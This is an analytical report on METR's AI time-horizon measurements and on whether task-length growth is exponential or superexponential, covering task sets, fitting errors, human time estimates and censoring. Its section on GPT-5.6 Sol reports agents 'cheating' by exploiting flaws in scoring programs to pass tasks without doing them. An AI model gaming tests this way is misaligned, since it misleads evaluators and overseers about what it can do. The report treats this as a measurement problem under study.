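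The timing does not identify reinforcement learning as the cause either, because over the same few months companies also let models use far more computing power while answering. Both changes have limits, since a company can't keep multiplying the cost of every answer. But they could reach those limits at different times, so even if the speed-up is temporary, there is little basis for predicting the month when it will end.

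The boost from giving reinforcement learning a larger share of compute could also stop mattering before it runs out. If AI systems speed up research enough, companies will find better training methods faster, which could make up for the fading boost. The forum post describes this as possible in 2028, once horizons reach about six months of work. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which would put it much earlier. If the doubling time stays near four months through 2027, that could therefore reflect a shrinking boost from reinforcement learning and a growing one from AI research, but a fitted curve would show only a straight line on a log scale.

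A slowdown would not rule out the later bend that Lifland expects, at tasks of weeks to months. If the 50% horizon were 35 hours at the end of 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would stay below one working month until early 2028. The measurements from 2026 and 2027 would therefore favor the reinforcement-learning explanation but hardly test Lifland's.

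## How task selection and human time estimates affect the measured growth rate

Each of METR's time horizons depends on which tasks METR chose and how long it estimates they take a person. If either choice makes old models look weaker or new ones look stronger, the trend line steepens even if the models' abilities are unchanged. After Claude Opus 4.6 nearly doubled the previous record, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be only a statistical artifact. METR and several outside analysts have since recalculated the horizons with other tasks, human times and fitting methods, and their results show roughly how much of the steepening depends on each choice.

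### The same models on new tasks

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks from the HCAST collection and removed 15. It also revised 53 others, giving 26 of them new human time estimates. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or a loophole that let agents pass without doing the work. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the record at release to affect the trend.

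| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

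Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones both steepen the trend. GPT-5 came out 877 days after the first version of GPT-4. Over that period, the horizon grew 26-fold on TH1, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On TH1.1 it grew 61-fold, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. GPT-4's lower estimate and GPT-5's higher estimate on TH1.1 each added about 0.63 doublings.

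The same thing happened to the fitted trends:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the most relevant news in the release for people who follow AI was that METR now estimated much faster progress. But for the period since 2023, the estimate changed mostly because METR ran many of the same models on different tasks.

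The figure for 2019 onwards stayed the same partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and instead joined their TH1 horizons to the TH1.1 horizons of later models. Cutting GPT-4's horizon by 35% moves 0.63 doublings from the years before GPT-4 to the years after it. If the new tasks would also have lowered the three older models' horizons, some of the bend in the trend at 2023 comes from joining two scales. METR noted that the joined trend was slightly less linear than the old one. Growth since 2023 was 1.2 times as fast as growth over the whole period on TH1, and 1.5 times as fast on TH1.1.

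In the last two rows of the table, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by 34% on TH1 and 32% on TH1.1. The speed-up around 2024 therefore appears in both task sets, and the new tasks changed the slope of the recent trend without making it noticeably more curved.

METR also switched the software that runs the agents from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both. Two older models had shorter horizons on Inspect than on Vivaria (6.0 minutes against 9.2 for GPT-4o, and 78 against 94 for o3), but Claude Sonnet 4.5's was longer, at 164 minutes against 122. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran on both frameworks had almost the same horizon on each. The first version of GPT-4 ran on Vivaria for both sets of tasks, so its 35% drop must have come from the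 tasks or from chance.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set better overall. The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls within TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 shares most of its tasks with TH1.

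A small number of tasks can have this much influence because few tasks in the test are near any one model's horizon. According to the forum post *how to game the metr plot*, the models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. That is good support for the long-run trend, but weaker support for any change of pace in 2025.

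Changing the kind of task affects the results much more than changing the mix. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' work. He put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while METR-style extrapolations gave values 33 to 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations did. Four months is only about one doubling at METR's recent pace, which is too short to establish a different trend, but the gap in level is harder to dismiss.

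### Fitting choices that affect the newest models most

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The fit had included regularization, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line farther from the middle of the task range, so the mistake lengthened the horizons of strong agents and shortened those of weak ones. This steepened the trend from both ends, as the move to TH1.1 had.

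Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. This has little effect on the growth rate measured over a long period. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's did not change, the doubling time between them would go from 151 to 159 days. Over the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the same cut would lengthen the doubling time from 113 to 130 days. Claims about recent acceleration use short periods, so errors of this kind affect them most.

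The mistake led METR to check its other assumptions, and most of the reasonable alternatives also shortened the 50% horizons of recent models. METR tried curves that allow for occasional failures on very short tasks. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, since research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. METR also tried methods that don't assume a particular curve shape, such as averaging the success rate over tasks of similar length. Across the recent models, these alternatives reduced 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

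The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon because METR's curve has only two parameters and can't fit short and long tasks separately. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR wrote that an agent's 80% horizon can get shorter when the agent improves on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon. Lifland would expect the gap between the two horizons to widen if growth were superexponential, but the fitting method can also widen it.

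Analysts disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, they are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. This affects all the models similarly, so the post estimates that correcting it would change forecast dates by no more than about a year.

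### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats the human time of each task as exact. METR checked how wrong these times might be by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with the times people later took. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates were within a factor of four.

Random errors of this size don't cancel out for the longest tasks. A task listed at 20 hours could be a 10-hour task whose time was overestimated or a 40-hour task whose time was underestimated. The first is more likely because METR has fewer very long tasks, so the tasks with the longest listed times are on average shorter than listed. This lengthens the measured horizons of the strongest agents and has little effect on the others.

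METR estimated the effect of errors in the human times using SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added random errors of a known size to the human times, refitted the horizons, and repeated this 200 times for each of several error sizes. The horizon of Opus 4.6 rose as the errors grew. METR then extrapolated this relationship back to zero error and got a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours. The adjustment made no substantial difference for models released before Opus 4.5.

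The extrapolation is very uncertain. When METR added errors about as large as those already in the data, the horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by 0% to 150%. METR could not rule out a true reduction of up to 60%. As a cruder check, it capped every human time at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

The next table shows how these adjustments to Opus 4.6 would change the pace over the year before its release. It keeps Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour because the adjustments have little effect on models of that strength.

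| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with the March correction | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | 109 days |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

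All of these doubling times are well below the long-run 196 days, so measurement errors are unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. But the doubling time in the last row is slightly longer than the 131-day average since 2023. If that estimate is right, growth has been faster since 2023 but did not speed up further in 2025, which is consistent with a faster exponential.

The data are weakest for the long tasks, which determine the latest horizons. In TH1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. In TH1, it had measured 6 of 14.

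ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published a reanalysis in late November that carries errors in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. It takes into account that some tasks have only a few human attempts, that many attempts failed, and that METR estimated some times without any successful attempt. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

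- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then look longer.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds 1.2 doublings to each and leaves the slope unchanged, which would explain why the horizons moved much more than the trend. At a doubling time of four months, every forecast date would shift by about five months. Counting failed attempts raises some horizons more than others, but the effect on the trend is small. If it raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, it would add only 0.2 doublings to the 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The result should carry less weight than METR's own analysis because it comes from a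 pseudonymous forum post and AI wrote nearly all of the code.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the slope. If they did, METR's time estimates would be too low for long tasks but about right for short ones, and the newest models' measured horizons would be too short. For example, if typical professionals needed twice the listed time for 12-hour tasks and exactly the listed time for one-hour tasks, the horizon would have grown 24-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 instead of 12-fold, and doubled every 75 days instead of every 97.

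This bias would mean that true growth is faster than METR's chart shows, while random errors in the longest tasks mean it is slower. If the bias applied only to tasks longer than about an hour, correcting it would also bend the line upward in 2025, because earlier models had shorter horizons. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's human sample "exceedingly small" and biased towards the researchers' peers, and argues that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The objection is strong when someone reads a 12-hour horizon as a fact about ordinary programmers, but weaker against the growth rate, because an unrepresentative sample distorts that rate only if the distortion changes with task length.

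### Equal multiples and equal gains in ability

Because difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, as Nguyen and Fithian found, a doubling of the horizon doesn't represent the same gain in ability everywhere on METR's chart. They used METR's results for 26 AI models on TH1.1 and estimated how hard each task is for AI instead of assuming that difficulty follows from its length. In their main model, the probability that agent j completes task i on one attempt is

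p = σ(α_j − β·θ_i)

where α_j is the agent's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for every agent. A task's difficulty is the sum of three parts:

θ_i = f(log2 t_i) + (an effect shared by the task's family) + (an effect specific to the task)

Here t_i is the human time, and f is a flexible curve that can level off but never fall. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. The model also allows for the fact that repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. This approach, called item-response theory, estimates test takers' ability and question difficulty together and is common in educational testing.

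Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the flexible curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The curve predicted them better than a straight line with one slope for all agents on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting that they tried, although for most individual agents the difference was too small to be conclusive. It moved the estimated horizons of some agents in the 2 to 15 minute range outside METR's 95% intervals, but for the strongest agents it gave nearly the same results as the straight line.

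Where f is flat, a rise in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes looks like a nearly fourfold gain in capability on METR's chart, but the model's chance of success barely rises on tasks of any length.

As a simplified example, suppose ability grows at a constant rate and the horizon normally doubles every six months, but each doubling of human time between 2 and 30 minutes adds only a fifth of the usual difficulty. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings, which would normally take 23 months but here takes less than five. After that, the horizon doubles every six months again. The chart would show a burst of acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though ability grew steadily throughout.

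The record horizon was in this stretch in 2023 and 2024, when it rose from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to o1's 38 minutes. If METR's chart showed this effect, doublings would have been easier before 2025 and harder since. That would tend to hide superexponential growth, in which later doublings take less time, so the flat stretch can't explain why doubling times were shorter in 2025 than in 2023.

However, METR's chart hardly shows the effect. Its points match Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match the improved horizons. In METR's method, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β, so if β is the same for every agent, the horizon is just ability on another scale. Each agent's α is estimated from its results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only part of the range, so forcing f to be straight hardly changes the estimates. Converting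 ability back into human time requires the curved f, and METR's straight line makes this conversion inaccurate between 2 and 30 minutes.

METR's points are therefore better evidence about the growth of ability than about the exact length of task a model could do in 2023. Any bend in the points is also a bend in estimated ability, so correcting for the flat stretch would not remove it. Nguyen and Fithian did not test for a bend or dispute that growth has been exponential.

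Plotting ability doesn't establish which gains are equal, either. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argued that any claim about the pace of AI progress needs a scale on which each unit is the same improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in heat. He thinks no measure of AI provides one. On Nguyen and Fithian's scale, each unit multiplies an agent's odds of success on a given task by the same factor. This is a reasonable convention, but another could turn a straight line into a curve. "Superexponential" therefore describes growth in human time on METR's tasks, and someone who measures ability differently could accept all of METR's data and see no acceleration.

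### Measuring agents against people's success rates

The human-relative horizon in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* is the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the one METR fitted to its human participants. If people's curve has parameters α_h and β_h, the two curves cross at

log2 T = (α − α_h) / (β − β_h)

People's success rate falls relatively slowly as tasks get longer, with β_h = 0.38. Their curve crosses 50% at 98 minutes, which makes α_h about 2.51. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, β = 0.58 and α is about 4.26, so the two curves meet at log2 T = 1.75/0.20, or about 8.75, which makes T a little over seven hours. As β approaches β_h, the denominator, β − β_h, approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity.

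This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Most of the difference comes from the formula. With β fixed at 0.58, each unit of α adds 1/0.58 = 1.7 doublings to METR's horizon and 1/(0.58 − 0.38) = 5 doublings to the human-relative one. The human-relative horizon therefore doubles 2.9 times as often, which turns a 6.8-month doubling time into 2.3 months. This would happen even if every agent had the same slope and ability grew steadily, so the faster pace is not evidence that AI is improving faster than METR thought.

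The statistical case for hyperbolic growth in the human-relative horizon rests on Akaike weights, which sum to 1 across the curves being compared. The hyperbolic curve got 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's own horizon, the two were nearly tied, with 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbolic. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the weights depend heavily on which models are included.

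On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a β of 0.40 and an α of about 3.27, so the curves cross at 0.76/0.02 = 38 doublings of one minute, or a few hundred billion minutes. With unrounded numbers, the post got 444 billion minutes, which is more than 800,000 years. It cautioned against taking this literally, because both people and the model have success rates near zero on tasks that long. By METR's fitted curve, people succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks.

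One commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argued that the model behind the number must be wrong unless someone could show that Claude was already a superhuman coder. The reply was that Claude had caught up only with METR's participants, who had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The post had already tested what would happen if better-motivated people did better on 16-hour tasks. The table gives its results, with the horizons in the last row calculated from the formula above.

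| People's success rate on 16-hour tasks | Horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Fitted date when AI beats people at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's fitted curve) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes | September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes | December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | about 13 minutes | about 6 minutes | April 2027 |

Raising people's success rate on the longest tasks from 22% to 50% cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from hundreds of thousands of years to 36 minutes, which puts it behind the older model. The date when AI catches up with people moves much less, from September 2026 to December 2026 or April 2027. The measure is defended on the basis of this stability, but a hyperbolic curve always reaches infinity at some date, so the defense assumes the conclusion the measure is meant to support. When the post extended only the trend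 in the slope β, the catch-up date was around 2029, with wide error bars.

The commenter also doubted that agents' slopes were approaching the human one, because the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on β, had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The reply was that the trend was statistically significant among OpenAI's models (p ≈ 0.04) but became significant across all companies only when Opus 4.5 was added. METR's finding that a shared slope predicts best supports the commenter, because the human-relative horizon never becomes infinite if agents share a slope steeper than people's.

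The later measurements show how much the result depends on small differences in slope. Keeping METR's original human curve, which the new tasks might also have changed, the formula gives the following horizons on TH1.1:

| Model | Release date | β | Approximate human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.47 | 650 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.41 | trillions of minutes |
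| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.56 | 2,500 hours |

On the same tasks as before, Opus 4.5's horizon was 444 billion minutes, and switching to TH1.1 cut it to a few months of work. Mythos Preview is the strongest of the three models, but its horizon is far shorter than Opus 4.6's because its success rate drops faster as tasks get longer.

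## Measurements beyond sixteen hours and the new long tasks

A faster exponential and a superexponential differ clearly only at long horizons, which METR measures least well. The two curves compared earlier both start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour. The exponential, which doubles every four months, reaches sixteen hours in late June 2026, when AI 2027's superexponential is at eighteen hours, and the two are even closer before then. METR considers measurements above sixteen hours on TH1.1 unreliable, so its reliable range ends about where the curves start to diverge.

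### Five tasks at the top of the range

METR (2026) added longer tasks when it built TH1.1, but only five of its 228 tasks take a person sixteen hours or more. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that it had to build new tasks because most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less.

A simplified case shows why five tasks are too few. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks in the set take 24 hours. METR's logistic curve has two parameters, so the success rates at eight and 24 hours determine it.

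| Success on 24-hour tasks | Fitted β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.95 | 18 hours |
| 60% | 0.44 | 46 hours |
| 67% | 0.26 | 157 hours |
| 80% | below zero | none |

With five 24-hour tasks, solving three instead of two raises the horizon from 18 hours to 46. If the agent solves four, it has no horizon, because its success rate then rises with task length and the curve never falls to 50%. METR's actual fit is steadier because it also uses the shorter tasks, but a strong agent passes nearly all of those, so they provide little information about where it starts to fail.

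The upper end of the confidence interval is even more fragile, because each bootstrap sample leaves out some tasks by chance. If METR drew the 228 tasks without drawing families first, the chance that a sample contained none of k particular tasks would be about e^(−k). If an agent consistently failed only two long tasks, 13% of samples would include neither. The figure would be 5% for three tasks and 1.8% for four. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of samples exceed. So when an agent consistently fails three long tasks or fewer, the upper end comes from samples in which nothing limits the horizon, and it can be almost any number. Drawing families first makes this more likely if the failed tasks belong to the same family, because they are then left out together.

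### Claude Mythos Preview

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about values above sixteen hours. It gave the 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours isn't a statistical minimum, because the interval extends well below it. The upper end is nearly twice the length of METR's longest tasks, so it depends entirely on extending the fitted curve past the data.

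Mythos Preview came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about twelve hours. The pace between the two models depends on which value in the interval an analyst uses:

| Horizon of Mythos Preview | Doublings since Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (lower end) | −0.5 | none, the horizon shrank |
| 16 hours | 0.4 | about 5 months |
| 17.4 hours (the estimate Malo and colleagues used) | 0.5 | just under 4 months |
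| 55 hours (upper end) | 2.2 | 4 weeks |

The average over the previous year was 97 days. The middle two rows suggest a modest slowdown, and the last row suggests a very large speedup. The extremes are less likely than the interval implies because both models attempted the same tasks. Still, a single model at the top of the range can't show whether growth sped up.

Even a perfect measurement of Mythos Preview wouldn't have done much to distinguish the superexponential from the four-month curve, because the two crossed at about ten hours around the model's release in April.

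The next models should have been more informative, but there were few new measurements. By early September, METR had added no models to its page after Mythos Preview, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a time horizon. METR published figures for one other model that summer in a separate post.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR gave three possible values for its 50% horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the agent cheated.

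An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in each agent's thousand or so runs. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score of a suspicious run.

Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the lowest horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives something in between. None of these is clearly right. An agent that cheated has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving the runs out works only if agents cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks. If they cheat mostly when they are stuck, leaving the runs out removes attempts that would have failed, and the horizon comes out too long.

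The simplified case from earlier shows how much the scoring of cheating can change the horizon, even when the agent and tasks stay the same. Suppose the agent makes six attempts at each of five 24-hour tasks, and of those 30 attempts it honestly passes 12, honestly fails 6 and cheats on 12. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR leaves those runs out and 80% if they count as passes. According to the table, the horizon is then 18 hours, 157 hours or undefined, respectively.

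The real figures give three different histories of 2026. The next table counts to late June.

| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Doubling time since Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | none, the horizon is slightly shorter | 139 days |
| 71 hours | 55 days | 79 days |
| 270 hours | 31 days | 60 days |

Using the lowest value, only Mythos Preview had raised the record since February, while using the highest, the doubling time had fallen from 97 days to about a month. At that date, the four-month curve and AI 2027's superexponential differed by only 13%, but the choice of scoring rule changed the measurement by a factor of 24. METR did not consider the figures robust.

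The rule also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol affects the trend line, since the fit includes only models that set a record. At 11.3 hours, it falls just short of Opus 4.6 and is excluded. At 71 or 270 hours, it sets a new record and, as the last and highest point, influences the curve's shape more than any other model.

Cheating could distort the whole trend as well as a single measurement. If each new generation of models cheats more often and METR counts cheating as success, growth in horizons could look superexponential even if the models' honest ability grows at a constant rate. If METR counts cheating as failure, the same increase could look like a plateau.

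### How a ceiling biases a test for curvature

Recording "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 for models like Mythos Preview biases the test against superexponential growth. If horizons doubled every four months after reaching 16 hours, models released four and eight months later would have horizons of 32 and 64 hours, but the analyst would record 16 for both. A curve that levels off would then fit best, with a ceiling set by the length of METR's tasks.

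Using the number from the fitted curve instead tends to bias the test the other way. Random errors in the human times lengthen the strongest agents' horizons most, as they did for Opus 4.6. Errors in the longest horizons are also lopsided. In the simplified case, solving one more task out of five lengthened an 18-hour horizon by 28 hours, and solving another removed the limit entirely. One extra failure can't shorten a horizon nearly as much. Averaged over many models, these errors add a false upward bend.

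Dropping every point above sixteen hours removes models because of their results, which can make growth look slower than it is. Suppose several models have a true horizon of sixteen hours and their estimates scatter as widely as Mythos Preview's interval implies. About half the estimates come out above sixteen and are discarded. The rest average about eleven hours, so the trend line flattens near the cutoff even though growth hasn't slowed. Similarly, the rule keeps GPT-5.6 Sol if its horizon is 11.3 hours, which would show no growth, and drops it if its horizon is 71 hours.

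In the real series, the cutoff happens to have the opposite effect, because dropping the unreliable Mythos Preview measurement makes the acceleration at the end look stronger. Without it, the last record is Opus 4.6, and the doubling time from Opus 4.5 is 62 days. With Mythos Preview included at 17.4 hours, the doubling time from Opus 4.5 to the end of the series is 79 days.

Ending the series on a fixed date, chosen without looking at the horizons, avoids this bias but discards most of the evidence about curvature. A series that stops with Opus 4.6 ends when the superexponential and the four-month curve were 6% apart, which is too small a difference to detect with measurements that have errors of a factor of two.

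Statisticians call a measurement *censored* when they know only that it exceeds some limit. They ask how probable a curve makes any value above sixteen hours, which is better than comparing the curve with the number sixteen. By early September 2026, a curve doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would have reached only about six hours, so a reliable "at least 16" would count heavily against it. The four-month curve would be at 24 hours and the superexponential at 31, and both agree with "at least 16" equally well. Distinguishing between them requires tasks that the best models fail.

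### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported METR's results on longer tasks, as part of a wider assessment of how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. The new task set, TH2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can do doubles about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, describes the result as continued exponential growth.

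Both articles say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes 3.6 look like a slight acceleration. But METR's 2025 study gave about seven months, and four months is roughly the pace since 2024. A fair comparison has to match the period as well, because estimates that start in different years differ a great deal:

| Fit | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
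| TH1 | 2023 onwards | 5.4 months |
| TH1 | 2024 onwards | 3.6 months |
| TH1.1 | 2023 onwards | 4.3 months |
| TH1.1 | 2024 onwards | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | start date not given | 3.6 months |

If the new fit starts in 2023, the doubling time has fallen from 4.3 months to 3.6, which would mildly support the view that growth is still speeding up. If it starts in 2024, the doubling time has risen from 2.9 months to 3.6, which would be evidence against that view. In either case, some of the change would come from the new tasks, as it did with TH1.1.

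A single doubling time is an average, so even with a known start date it can't show whether growth steepened along the way. Under AI 2027's 10% rule, the average doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would be 3.7 months, practically the same as the reported figure. The pace within 2026 distinguishes the 10% rule from a constant doubling time. Between Opus 4.6 and Astra, horizons would double about every 3.2 months under the 10% rule, compared with every 3.6 months at a constant pace.

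If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours to 40 in the 210 days between those two models, doubling every 4.0 months. That would favor the constant pace. But on the unpublished tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, and starting from there gives a doubling time of 2.8 months. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion. The comparison also combines results from two task sets.

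The level of Astra's horizon doesn't show whether growth is faster than exponential either. An exponential doubling every 3.5 months would have reached 38 hours in early September, while the 10% rule gives 31. Both are close to 40 hours, and "about a working week" covers a wide range.

Naam also describes an estimate for the same period by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Todd converted Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths and estimated that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This agrees with METR's result, but any such conversion assumes that the relation between general capability and task length holds beyond the range METR measured. If task length had begun to rise faster than capability, as superexponential growth implies, the conversion would have missed it.

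### Estimated times for tasks that last weeks

Longer tasks solve the problem of the missing upper limit, because a model with a 40-hour horizon now has harder tasks to fail. But they also make the measurements depend more on estimated human times. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because METR hasn't timed people doing the tasks.

Timing three people who each attempt ten tasks of one working month would take about 5,000 hours, twice as long as all the attempts METR collected for TH1. Many of the 30 attempts would fail, and METR's method uses only the successful ones.

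Random errors in such estimates partly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low does not. If experts overestimated week-long tasks by 50%, a 40-hour horizon would really be 27 hours, and the doubling time since Opus 4.6 would be 6.0 months instead of 4.0. If the tasks took 50% longer than estimated, the horizon would be 60 hours and the doubling time 3.0 months.

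Errors in the estimated times of the longest tasks mostly change the newest horizons, so they could create or hide a curve in the trend. They matter more for the trend than the errors that ErnestScribbler tested, which barely changed the doubling time.

METR's published reasons for fitting an exponential don't address the latest data. On its time horizons page, METR answers a question about superexponential trends by citing the curve comparison in its 2025 study, which predates any horizon longer than a few hours.

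### Tasks that require judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that a program can't score. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have improved on the design task. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR would need to adopt a design for its own research. Faisal takes that view and calls the results promising but not usable. Two ratings a year apart can't provide a doubling time, because the gain between them might be large or small and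 isn't measured in human time. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Judgment tasks matter to the shape of the trend because Lifland's argument for superexponential growth depends on models getting better at planning and noticing mistakes. Reinforcement learning works well for programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, and its consequences may take months to appear. If models acquire judgment more slowly than they learn to write working code, each doubling of task length could become harder instead of easier as the work becomes more difficult to check.

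In a similar warning about its own results, Epoch AI says that progress on hard-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much as progress on programming and mathematics.

In follow-up work on other kinds of task, however, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels. If that also holds for judgment, the weaker results mean only a delay. The 33- to 41-fold gap that Naam found between extrapolated horizons and real research tasks is 5.0 to 5.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons on real research work would be 18 or 19 months behind the benchmark but rising just as steeply. But METR also found that agents' success fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, so part of the measured growth may be progress at passing tests.

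OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal figures for the share of research tasks that agents completed without help in March and October. These figures make it possible to check whether real work lags by a constant amount. The last three rows of the table below come from fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

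| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β of the fitted curve | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

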